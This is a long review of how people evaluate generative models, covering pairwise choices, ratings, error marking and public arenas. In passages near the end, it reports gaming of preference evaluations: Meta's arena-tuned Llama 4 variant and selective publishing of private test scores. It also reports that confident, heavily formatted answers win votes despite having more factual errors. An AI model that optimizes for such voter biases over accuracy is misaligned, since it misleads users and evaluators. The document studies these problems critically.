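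The evidence for painting over flaws is weaker than the table suggests. Eldesokey and colleagues also counted "extreme disagreement", where two raters' scores for a picture differ by at least 40% of the scale. This occurred for 62% of pictures under the five-point rating and none under painting. But the painting score is the share of the picture that a rater covers, so two raters can disagree this much only if the areas they paint differ by at least 40% of the picture. Flaws are rarely that large. In a later comparison, four models all scored between 0.995 and 0.998 for freedom from flaws, which suggests that raters painted over less than 1% of the picture on average.

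A flaw's size is also a poor measure of how much it matters. A sixth finger covers few pixels but can ruin a portrait, while a slightly odd sky might fill a third of the picture without bothering anyone. Eldesokey and colleagues take the near-perfect scores as a sign that recent models have largely solved visual flaws, but the scores would be much the same if every portrait had a small extra finger. The painted areas are most useful for showing developers where the flaws are. Measuring how serious they are would require raters to grade each one.

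The researchers chose absolute methods because a preference doesn't show what went wrong and because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. They compared several absolute methods only with one another, so their results show that a well-designed rating works better than a crude one, but not that it works better than a side-by-side test.

### When both outputs fail

*AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generated video with sound, combines paired comparisons with individual scores. Ten expert raters judged outputs for 85 tasks. They compared pairs of videos on speech, consistency of faces, plausible physics and overall agreement with the prompt, but scored each video separately on musical pitch and the text shown in the video.

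Suppose the prompt asks for a shop sign that says "OPEN", and both videos show meaningless shapes instead of the word. In a side-by-side test, raters would call this a tie, just as they would if both signs were perfect. Scoring each video as "good", "OK" or "poor" distinguishes the two cases. For speech, the researchers argue that people find it easier to say which of two voices sounds more natural than to score one voice by itself. The screen displayed any lines the characters were supposed to speak, so raters could check the words.

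Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons, like those in the test of Indian-language voices, would also distinguish the two kinds of tie. The winner of a comparison can still be unusable. If one shop sign is misspelled "OPNE" and the other is an illegible smear, the first wins even though the shop couldn't use either.

| Criterion | Method | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Comparison | 0.93 |
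| Text in the video | Separate scores | 0.91 |
| Overall agreement with the prompt | Comparison | 0.89 |
| Consistency of faces | Comparison | 0.85 |
| Plausible physics | Comparison | 0.85 |
| Musical pitch | Separate scores | 0.32 |

Kappa for pitch may be low because most of the ratings were the same, rather than because the raters were careless. When a prompt asked for particular notes or chords, all the models nearly always produced the wrong ones, so most ratings were at the bottom of the scale. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly all the answers are the same. If two raters each call 90 of 100 clips "poor" and the other ten "OK", they would agree on 82 clips by chance. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (88 − 82)/(100 − 82), or only 0.33.

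Zhou and colleagues chose a method for each criterion by reasoning about which would suit it, and didn't have raters judge any criterion with both methods. The high agreement shows that both methods can work with experts and clear instructions, but not that separate scores would have worked less well for speech.

### Judging variety from sets of pictures

Image generators often show several pictures at once and let the user pick. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) therefore argue for evaluating the whole grid, especially when people are looking for ideas. Four nearly identical pictures of lemons might each get a high rating, but the last three would give a designer few new ideas. They found that automatic scores matched human preferences better when the scores accounted for variety and the order in which people look at the pictures.

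Raters can directly compare the variety of two sets of images, but only if they know what should vary. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, tested this with sets whose correct ranking they had fixed in advance. When the question didn't name an attribute, raters were right only 30% of the time with four images per set and 27% with eight, no better than guessing. One set might show apples of many colours and the other different kinds of fruit in a single colour, so each is diverse in a different way.

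When the question named the attribute, such as colour, accuracy rose to 82.5% for sets of four but only to 53.3% for sets of eight, probably because eight pictures are hard to keep track of. When raters also had to count the variants in each set before choosing, accuracy for sets of eight reached 77.9%. Some of the remaining errors were in the answer key. One "diverse" set contained chairs made of metal, iron and aluminium, which looked so similar that every rater counted only three or four kinds.

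The main experiment compared five image models on 86 combinations of subject and attribute, with five raters for each pair of sets. Both this study and the video study used side-by-side comparison, but agreement was much higher here, above 0.8 for every pair of models. The image raters were counting colours, which leaves far less room for opinion than choosing a favourite video.

Albuquerque and colleagues built each model's sets by repeatedly drawing eight pictures from the same 20, so the sets overlapped and weren't independent evidence. The researchers therefore reduced all the votes on a subject to one result and tested how many subjects each model won. With no ties, a model must win at least 53 of the 86 subjects for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and neither lost significantly to any other model.

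The counts could also serve as an absolute measure, showing whether "more diverse" means three colours against two or eight against one. But variety isn't always desirable. A generator that draws blue and purple apples will score well on colour diversity, so the experimenter also needs to check that the pictures follow the prompt and look plausible.

### Real photographs as a fixed point

An experimenter can include real photographs in a pairwise test of realism as if they came from one more generator, much as speech researchers include human recordings. In a Bradley–Terry model, the photographs then provide a fixed reference point on the scale. If raters choose a generator's pictures over photographs in half of the pairs, the two look equally real on average. A generator chosen in only 20% of these pairs falls well short of photographic realism, even if it beats all its rivals.

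*TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs this way in an automatic measure of realistic texture, such as the surface of fur or stone. The program calculates how far a set of pictures is from a reference set of photographs. A second set of photographs scored 0.105, the baseline for real pictures. The 12 generators scored between 0.438 and 1.329, so even the closest was about four times as far from the reference set as the second set of photographs was.

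The researchers checked the measure against human judgement by having 24 people make 4,800 choices between two pictures, picking the one with the more realistic texture, and then turned these choices into a ranking. They also used an existing collection of pictures with MOS ratings for realism. The table shows how closely several automatic measures followed each kind of human judgement. A value near −1 is best, because a smaller distance should mean a more realistic picture.

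| Automatic measure | Correlation with MOS | Correlation with ranking from pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| TRIG | -0.75 | -0.75 |
| Gram-MMD, first version | -0.69 | -0.60 |
| Gram-MMD, second version | -0.74 | -0.28 |
| CMMD | +0.04 | -0.68 |
| FID | +0.27 | +0.47 |

The second version of Gram-MMD agrees with the MOS ratings almost as well as TRIG does but agrees poorly with the pairwise ranking, while CMMD shows the opposite pattern. The design of the human tests may explain this, but the tests also used different pictures, and one asked about realism in general while the other asked about texture. A developer who wants to replace raters with an automatic metric should therefore check the metric against the kind of judgement it will replace.

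Photographs used as a reference should show the same kinds of subject as the generated pictures and have the same resolution, or raters will respond to those differences instead. Xu and colleagues point out that real photographs contain blur and noise. Raters who associate sharpness with quality may choose a generated picture over a real one, so a generator that wins more than half its comparisons with photographs may only match people's idea of a photograph better than real ones do.

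### Choosing between a comparison and a rating

Comparing outputs seems better for judging overall preference, realism and natural motion, because people have no obvious unit for measuring them. Judging each output separately suits anything the prompt specifies exactly, such as the number of lemons or the words on a sign, because there is a right answer and the developer needs to know how often the generator gets it wrong. To judge variety, raters need to compare sets of outputs, preferably with counts.

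The evidence doesn't show that either design is more reliable in general. Agreement on comparisons ranged from about 0.1 for the ethics of videos to 0.93 for their speech, and agreement on separate ratings ranged from 0.32 for pitch to 0.91 for text. These figures come from different statistics and material, but the spread within each design is far larger than any consistent gap between them. Agreement seems to depend less on the design than on how precisely the question defines the criterion and how much the outputs differ. Of these studies, only the one by Wiles and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement on the same generated pictures, and it covered only prompt fidelity. For realism and visual quality, the case for comparison rests mostly on argument and on experiments with other material.

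The recipe website can use both designs by first counting how often each generator draws three lemons and a blue plate, and then asking people to choose between pictures that show both correctly. It should report the two results together, because a generator that wins most of the comparisons may have drawn only half its pictures correctly.

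## Text judged under different designs

Text takes effort to judge, and much of its quality is correctness, but people often miss errors when they read quickly. A listener notices a crackling voice within a second, while someone judging a recipe has to read it to the end and may still miss that the cooking time for the lentils is wrong. Text also has no perceptual reference, because two good answers to the same question may not share a single sentence.

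Researchers mostly use three designs to judge generated text. Raters score one text at a time, often on a five-point scale, choose between two texts side by side, or mark every error and rate its severity. Researchers mostly avoid ABX tests because the texts differ so much that telling them apart is too easy, and MUSHRA tests because they take too long.

### Marking errors

Translation researchers have developed error marking furthest. In their most detailed method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and calls it major or minor. A major error significantly changes the meaning. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, turn these marks into a score, where lower is better:

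score = 25 × passages of gibberish + 5 × other major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors.

Suppose a French recipe says "Faites cuire les lentilles 40 minutes à feu doux, puis salez."

| Translation | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Cook the lentils for 14 minutes over a low heat, then add salt." | Wrong time (major, accuracy): 5 | 5 |
| "Make cook the lentils for 40 minutes on a low fire, then add salt" | "Make cook" (minor, grammar): 1; "on a low fire" (minor, style): 1; no full stop (minor, punctuation): 0.1 | 2.1 |

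A reader who saw only the English would probably choose the first translation and end up with hard lentils, but the second scores better under MQM. The weights are a convention, though. If other minor errors counted for 3 points instead of 1, the second translation would score 6.1 and rank below the first.

A simpler method, error span annotation (ESA), drops the categories. The rater marks major and minor errors and then gives the whole passage a score from 0 to 100.

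### Chatbots judged by the reply and by the conversation

A chatbot can fail in a single reply or over many, for example by repeating itself. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, therefore tested ratings and choices both for each reply and for whole conversations. They compared Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot with three variants they expected to be worse. One had no minimum reply length, one was much smaller, and one had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on conversations.

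Crowdworkers exchanged six messages with a bot. In the per-reply choice, two bots each offered a reply at every turn, and the conversation continued with the reply the worker picked. In the per-conversation choice, workers read two finished conversations and said which bot they would prefer to talk to. For the ratings, workers talked to one bot, judged each reply as it came, and gave the bot a score from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers also tried the per-conversation choice on conversations that each bot held with itself.

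The table shows how often BlenderBot beat each variant on the preference question. For the ratings, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of two bots' ratings and counted how often BlenderBot scored higher.

| BlenderBot against | Choice per reply | Choice per conversation | Choice per bot-only conversation | Rating per reply | Rating per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
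| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| No conversation training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Each difference between the bots was easiest to detect with a different method. Length is obvious when two conversations are side by side, but people who saw only one bot hardly responded to it. Choosing between replies at each turn worked best for detecting the bot that hadn't been trained on conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice a nonsensical reply during their own conversation but may overlook it when reading someone else's.

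The smaller model was the hardest to tell apart from BlenderBot. Whole-conversation ratings gave BlenderBot its largest lead, but that lead was only one point larger than the next method's and came from about 68 ratings per bot. On the question of which bot sounded more human, whole-conversation ratings gave BlenderBot 66%, and the next highest method gave it 61%.

The 93% partly reflects how the researchers counted. They ignored the first reply and counted each conversation as a win for the bot that won more of the remaining turns. Counting every reply equally gives 80%, still the highest figure in its row. For the bot without a minimum length, the same change lowers the result from 74% to 63%, well below the figure from per-conversation choices.

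A high win rate for BlenderBot suggests a good test only if BlenderBot really is better. That is doubtful in the length comparison, since some workers said they picked the shorter reply because it was "simple" or "direct". The method that gave 82% may be the most sensitive to length but not to quality.

Ratings had practical drawbacks too. They varied so much from day to day that the team had to test all four bots at the same time, and the last few replies seemed to influence the final score most. But ratings took less time. Workers spent about 4.4 hours rating each bot on all three of the study's questions (preference, humanness and interest), while choosing between two bots took about six hours per pair for each question. At those rates, rating all four bots on all three questions takes about 18 hours, and comparing all six pairs takes more than 100.

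Smith and colleagues also mixed per-reply and per-conversation choices. The mixture did reasonably well on length but never beat the best single method on the preference question. They tested only three pairs of bots, so their explanations of why each method succeeded remain hypotheses.

### Translations side by side

Translators can mark errors while comparing two texts. Song and colleagues had professionals judge Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations in three ways: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and a side-by-side ranking without error marking. In the ranking, raters called one translation better or much better, or said the two were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers picked ten pairs of systems of similar quality, so the differences were hard to find.

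| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Agreement was low throughout, but error marking became much more consistent when translators saw both versions. If two translations contain the same mistake, a translator should mark it in both. Translators did this for only 27% of shared errors in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German when they saw one translation at a time, compared with 68% and 79% when they saw the two side by side. Marking a shared mistake in only one version makes two equally good translations look different, which probably explains why ordinary MQM produced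 so few ties.

With side-by-side MQM, translators also marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations. They had earlier classed some of these as style or terminology errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found many errors that the translators had missed the first time. The English–German results showed no similar shift.

Ranking alone cost about a third less than MQM, and all three methods favoured the same system in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, ranking reversed the order, but the difference was not significant. In Song and colleagues' significance tests, ranking separated more pairs of systems than either form of MQM, so the tests don't support their suspicion that ranking, with its many ties, misses subtle differences. The ties may even help if they replace differences caused only by careless marking. But ranking doesn't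 give the developer a list of errors to fix or show whether the better translation is fit to publish.

The team collected the ordinary MQM marks in 2023 and the side-by-side MQM marks and rankings in 2024. The translators had therefore already seen the texts when they marked them side by side, which may explain some of the improvement. This is less of a problem when comparing side-by-side MQM with ranking, because both were done in 2024.

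The test in *Contrastive ESA* is the closest thing to MUSHRA for text. Professional translators saw up to four translations of a document on one screen, marked the errors in each, and scored each from 0 to 100 without a reference. Written descriptions of the scores replaced anchors. For example, a score of 45 to 60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision.

Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. The average gap between two people's scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17. Adding a fourth translation brought no further gain. However, translators marked 1.5 errors per passage with three translations on screen and 1.9 with one, so some of the time saved may have come from less thorough checking. By contrast, Song and colleagues' side-by-side screen had helped translators find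 more of the serious errors in Chinese–English translations.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Rating answers and comparing them directly can give different results, even though someone who rates one answer 5 and another 4 would be expected to choose the first. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers from Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Independently, they collected choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The two methods disagreed in 59% of 500 comparisons.

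The conflict is milder than that figure suggests. The ratings and the choice favoured opposite answers in only 14% of the comparisons. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. People using the same method also disagreed often. A fourth person's choice matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side had said "equal". Much of the conflict between ratings and choices is probably ordinary disagreement between people.

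The choice of method still affected which model looked best. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca, one using ratings as feedback and one using choices. They measured how often each version beat a fixed rival and compared that win rate with the original Alpaca's.

| Improvement over the original Alpaca | Judged by choices | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Version built with choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
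| Version built with ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

A developer who asked people to choose between the two versions would have picked the first with some confidence, but would have had no good reason to pick either if people had rated them instead, because a gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

Small differences between individual ratings mean especially little. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) took conversations that Amazon Alexa users had rated from 1 to 5 and asked two experts to choose the better one in each pair. The experts preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time when the users' ratings differed by one point, which is close to chance, and 16% of the time when they differed by four. The ratings also made limited use of the scale, since 44% of them were a 5. Users and experts may want different things from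 a chatbot, so the difference in method may be only part of the explanation.

The same person may choose differently when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The paper then tested its models only on the "much better" choices. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the close cases that a developer needs to tell two good models apart.

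Many votes can produce a reliable ranking even when individual choices are unstable, because random errors average out, but errors that all go in the same direction remain.

### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found such an error in how people judge facts. They first had crowdworkers check 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of fault, while a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the request lowered it much less.

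The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were advised to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers. The table leaves out the models' refusals.

| Style of the answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
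|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the researchers' order. They found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers did better with the researchers partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

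The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so they were not neutral judges. Their 300 answers were also split across five styles, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. But the gap between the two columns for confident answers is much too large to be due to chance. A preference test could therefore reward a model for sounding confident, and more votes would only make the wrong result look more certain. Length and formatting can similarly sway public votes.

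Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers to a different question. Workers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression had apparently affected their judgement of the details.

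### Giving experts enough time

Professional raters can miss errors too if they work quickly. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-examined English–Russian translations from a 2024 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation, a yearly event that sets the standard for the field. They compared the contest's own ESA marks with new marks from in-house raters, who also used ESA, and from 13 professional translators, who used RATE, a new method with five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

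| | Contest raters (ESA) | In-house raters (ESA) | Professional translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Distinct quality groups among eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The first two groups used the same method, yet the in-house raters marked five times as many errors, so who marks the errors and how long they take seem to matter more than the method. The professionals caught 90% of the errors that the contest raters marked, while the contest raters caught only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked.

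Scoring accuracy and fluency separately exposed a difference that a single score would not have shown. The human translation and the best machine translation, by a system called Dubformer, both averaged 83.9 out of 100, but Dubformer scored higher on accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) and the human scored higher on fluency (87.1 to 84.1). A publisher of safety manuals could therefore reasonably choose Dubformer, while a publisher of novels could choose the human translation.

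No group used both methods, so the study can't isolate what RATE contributes. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system produced one of the eight translations, though it came fourth in the overall RATE scores.

Single error marks, especially for minor errors, are weaker evidence than the scores built from them, and a longer list of errors is not necessarily more accurate. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) used the RATE marks as an answer key and measured how well other human marks matched them. The human raters found 47% of the errors in the key, and 44% of the errors they marked were in it. For severe errors, both figures rose to 65%. An automatic marker, GEMBA-MQM, found 20% of the errors. The human raters did better at judging whole translations, agreeing with the key about which of two was better 75% of the time.

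### What a preference for a text can support

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of the judgments used to train chatbots don't reflect real preferences. People with no opinion often answer anyway to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. In harmfulness ratings of prompts and responses, leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

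According to the paper, preferences are more trustworthy when one answer is clearly better and raters agree on what they are judging. Repeating questions can reveal raters who have no stable opinion, but it can't show whether raters understood the question as intended. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "supportive", both will answer consistently.

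A preference test works well when readers can judge the quality being compared from the text alone. People can say which of two birthday greetings is warmer, or which of two correct explanations is easier to follow. The test doesn't support a claim about accuracy if readers can't check the facts, don't know the language of the source, or have no time to look for mistakes. In those cases, someone with the right knowledge has to mark the errors. A rating can't replace this check, because a rater who misses an error will score the text too high under any design.

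Checking every answer is usually too expensive, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often a model is wrong. If an expert finds serious errors in 10 of 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%. 100 passages would take about ten and a half hours at the pace of Popov and colleagues' translators.

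## Evidence from users: public voting sites and live product experiments

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the prompts and recruited the raters. People who use generative models for their own purposes also provide evidence, through their votes on arenas (public websites where visitors compare anonymous outputs) and their behaviour in live A/B experiments.

### How an arena works

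The largest arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later took the name LMArena, and now goes by Arena. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A visitor types a prompt of their own.
2. The site sends it to two models and shows both answers without names.
3. The visitor votes for the better answer. They can send follow-up messages first, which go to the same two models.
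4. The site reveals the names and picks new models for the next prompt.

The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Arena also shares some of the feedback with the companies whose models it ranks, according to its *How It Works*. Image and video arenas show two pictures or clips instead of two written answers. Speech and music arenas do the same with audio clips, but voters have to play them one after the other.

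Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking on 22 November. It reports more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users across the whole site. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) put the combined votes from Arena and a second operator, Artificial Analysis, at more than 28 million in February across five picture and video categories.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking in November with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model (an expected win rate of 51%) and 34 ahead of the fifteenth (55%). A direct comparison of the top two would need about 19,600 decisive votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 51–49 preference. Few laboratories could afford to collect that many votes, and most customers wouldn't notice such a small difference.

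### Visitors' own prompts and a changing field

Every system in a controlled preference test answers the same prompts, but almost every battle in an arena has a different prompt, written by the person who votes. This makes the prompts realistic, and the voters know what they wanted. For example, a tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord knows whether its tone is right, which a hired rater can only guess.

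Public voting sites don't check whether voters are attentive or know the subject. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not recognise a wrong one. Voters also choose to take part, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may differ from a company's customers.

The opponents also change as new models arrive and old ones leave. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for differences between opponents, but it assumes that a model's strength stays the same whatever people ask. If one model left in 2024 and another arrived in 2026, the prompts and voters may have changed in between.

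The operator can also change the mix. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into battles in March 2026 and has counted those votes since May. These battles start in the middle of a conversation and involve longer, harder requests and more programming. Arena warned that some scores might shift slightly as it added the older votes, although the models had not changed.

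*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from the data company Scale AI, describes a ranking built on comparisons of this kind. People use a chatbot normally and occasionally see a request to compare its answer with one from a randomly chosen rival. This method reaches people who came to get something done, but the request still interrupts them and makes them aware that they are judging.

### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

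Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" placed near the top of the arena, but Meta offered a different model for download. The arena's operator wrote in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

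The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which the model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, reports that the model answered "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emoji. The version that Meta had released came 32nd when the site added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

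Visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, but it was a mistake to treat its score as evidence about the released model. Before relying on an arena score, a company should check that the version on the leaderboard is the one it can buy.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten private versions there between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

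Publishing only the best score gives an advantage even if all the versions are identical, because scores vary by chance. If a company submits 50 copies of one model and each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of the 50 scores will on average be about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors.

The operator's estimate is similar. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive, which is true if the advantage comes from luck alone.

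The gain is larger if the versions really differ, because the company can then pick the one that visitors like best. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator's technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

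Singh and colleagues also submitted real models. Two identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for release scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. A 17-point gap would arise by chance about one time in four, but the researchers argued that a company can exploit such chance differences by publishing only the higher score. The candidates' 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, and if the difference is real, it would persist with new votes.

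LMArena sees no problem with choosing the better candidate, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if arena visitors want the same things as the model's eventual users. If they don't, a company that tests 27 versions will find the one best suited to the arena, while a rival that submits only one version can't.

LMArena said it would let every company test several versions, as capacity allowed. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the company picked the version that best suited visitors' tastes. Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for avoiding the main issue, which was that companies could still hide the scores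 of the versions they rejected. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing all the scores.

### Unequal shares of the votes

Models also appeared in the arena at very different rates. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% combined.

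LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said the study had wrongly put the share of open models at 8.8%, and that the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The study gives 8.9% for models whose developers release everything and counts open-weight models separately. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

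Extra battles make a model's score more precise and give its developer more examples of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues tested how useful such examples are by training versions of a model on equal amounts of data, with different shares drawn from the arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

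The experiment shows that a model can get much better at arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere. It can't show how many points the training would add in the arena itself because, as LMArena pointed out, ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

The study also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. When models disappear, fewer comparisons connect those that remain, which makes the ranking less reliable. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

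Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and the operator's business depends on trust in its rankings.

### Correcting for length and formatting

The arena already had a correction for one of the experimental Llama 4's advantages. LMSYS, the research group that founded the arena, had wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once the analysis adjusted for answer length and markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect, according to Arena.

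The correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry model. A simplified version with length alone is

P(A beats B) = a × e^(βx) / (a × e^(βx) + b),

where a and b are the models' strengths and x is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. The software estimates β, the effect of length, from the votes at the same time as the strengths.

Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes 300 words and B writes 100, so x is 0.5. If β is also 0.5, A's odds rise by a factor of e^0.25, or 1.28, and A wins 56% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would put A about 43 points ahead. The corrected ranking gives them equal scores because it treats their answers as if they were the same length.

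Arena uses the same method for other biases. In battles that start from ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier conversation. Arena added a term for each bias. The ranking in *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also corrects for loading time.

These corrections can remove credit for real quality along with the bias. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed, and the formula can't distinguish that from padding. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and acknowledged the same difficulty, since answers with a positive tone might also be better.

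A style correction also does not account for factual mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges of accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

Surge AI checked 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had to name a winner, random clicking would produce about 50% disagreement. Such a high rate is hard to reconcile with the large, stable gaps between strong and weak chatbots, so the company may have checked mostly close contests or applied different standards from the voters. It also has a commercial reason to criticise unpaid voters, because it sells the work of paid evaluators.

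*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. The claim about persuasiveness is too strong when voters can check the answer, such as a program they can run. The claim about long tasks is more convincing, because users usually vote after one or two answers, long before anyone finds out whether the advice worked.

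### Two million votes on fixed prompts

*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) compared four image generators at the scale of an arena, with some of the control of a laboratory test. It gave all four models the same 282 prompts and generated four pictures per prompt with each. It then compared every picture with all those the other models made for the same prompt, which gave 96 pairs per prompt. Each pair received 26 votes on each of three questions, for a total of more than two million votes.

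The researchers reached 144,292 voters in 145 countries through mobile apps. The software translated the prompts into each phone's language, delayed people who answered too fast, and mixed in questions with obvious answers. The table shows the resulting Bradley–Terry strengths, scaled so that each row adds up to about 100.

| Question | Flux.1 | DALL-E 3 | MidJourney | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
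| Which image do you prefer? | 29.86 | 24.17 | 23.98 | 21.99 |
| Which is more plausible, with fewer odd things? | 29.61 | 22.92 | 23.37 | 24.09 |
| Which better reflects the caption? | 27.36 | 26.76 | 24.48 | 21.40 |

Flux.1 ranked first on every question, but its expected win rate against DALL-E 3 was 55% on preference and only 51% on matching the caption. Stable Diffusion ranked last on two questions but second on plausibility. An arena where voters only choose the better picture would not have shown that strength.

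Some of the smaller gaps may come from a technical fault that even two million votes can't correct. The fault made Stable Diffusion produce bland or senseless pictures for 19 prompts. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen say this affected about 1.5% of all comparisons and consider it negligible. But Stable Diffusion took part in only half the comparisons, so the fault affected about 3% of its own. If it lost nearly all of those, they would account for roughly half of its 48–52 deficit against MidJourney on preference.

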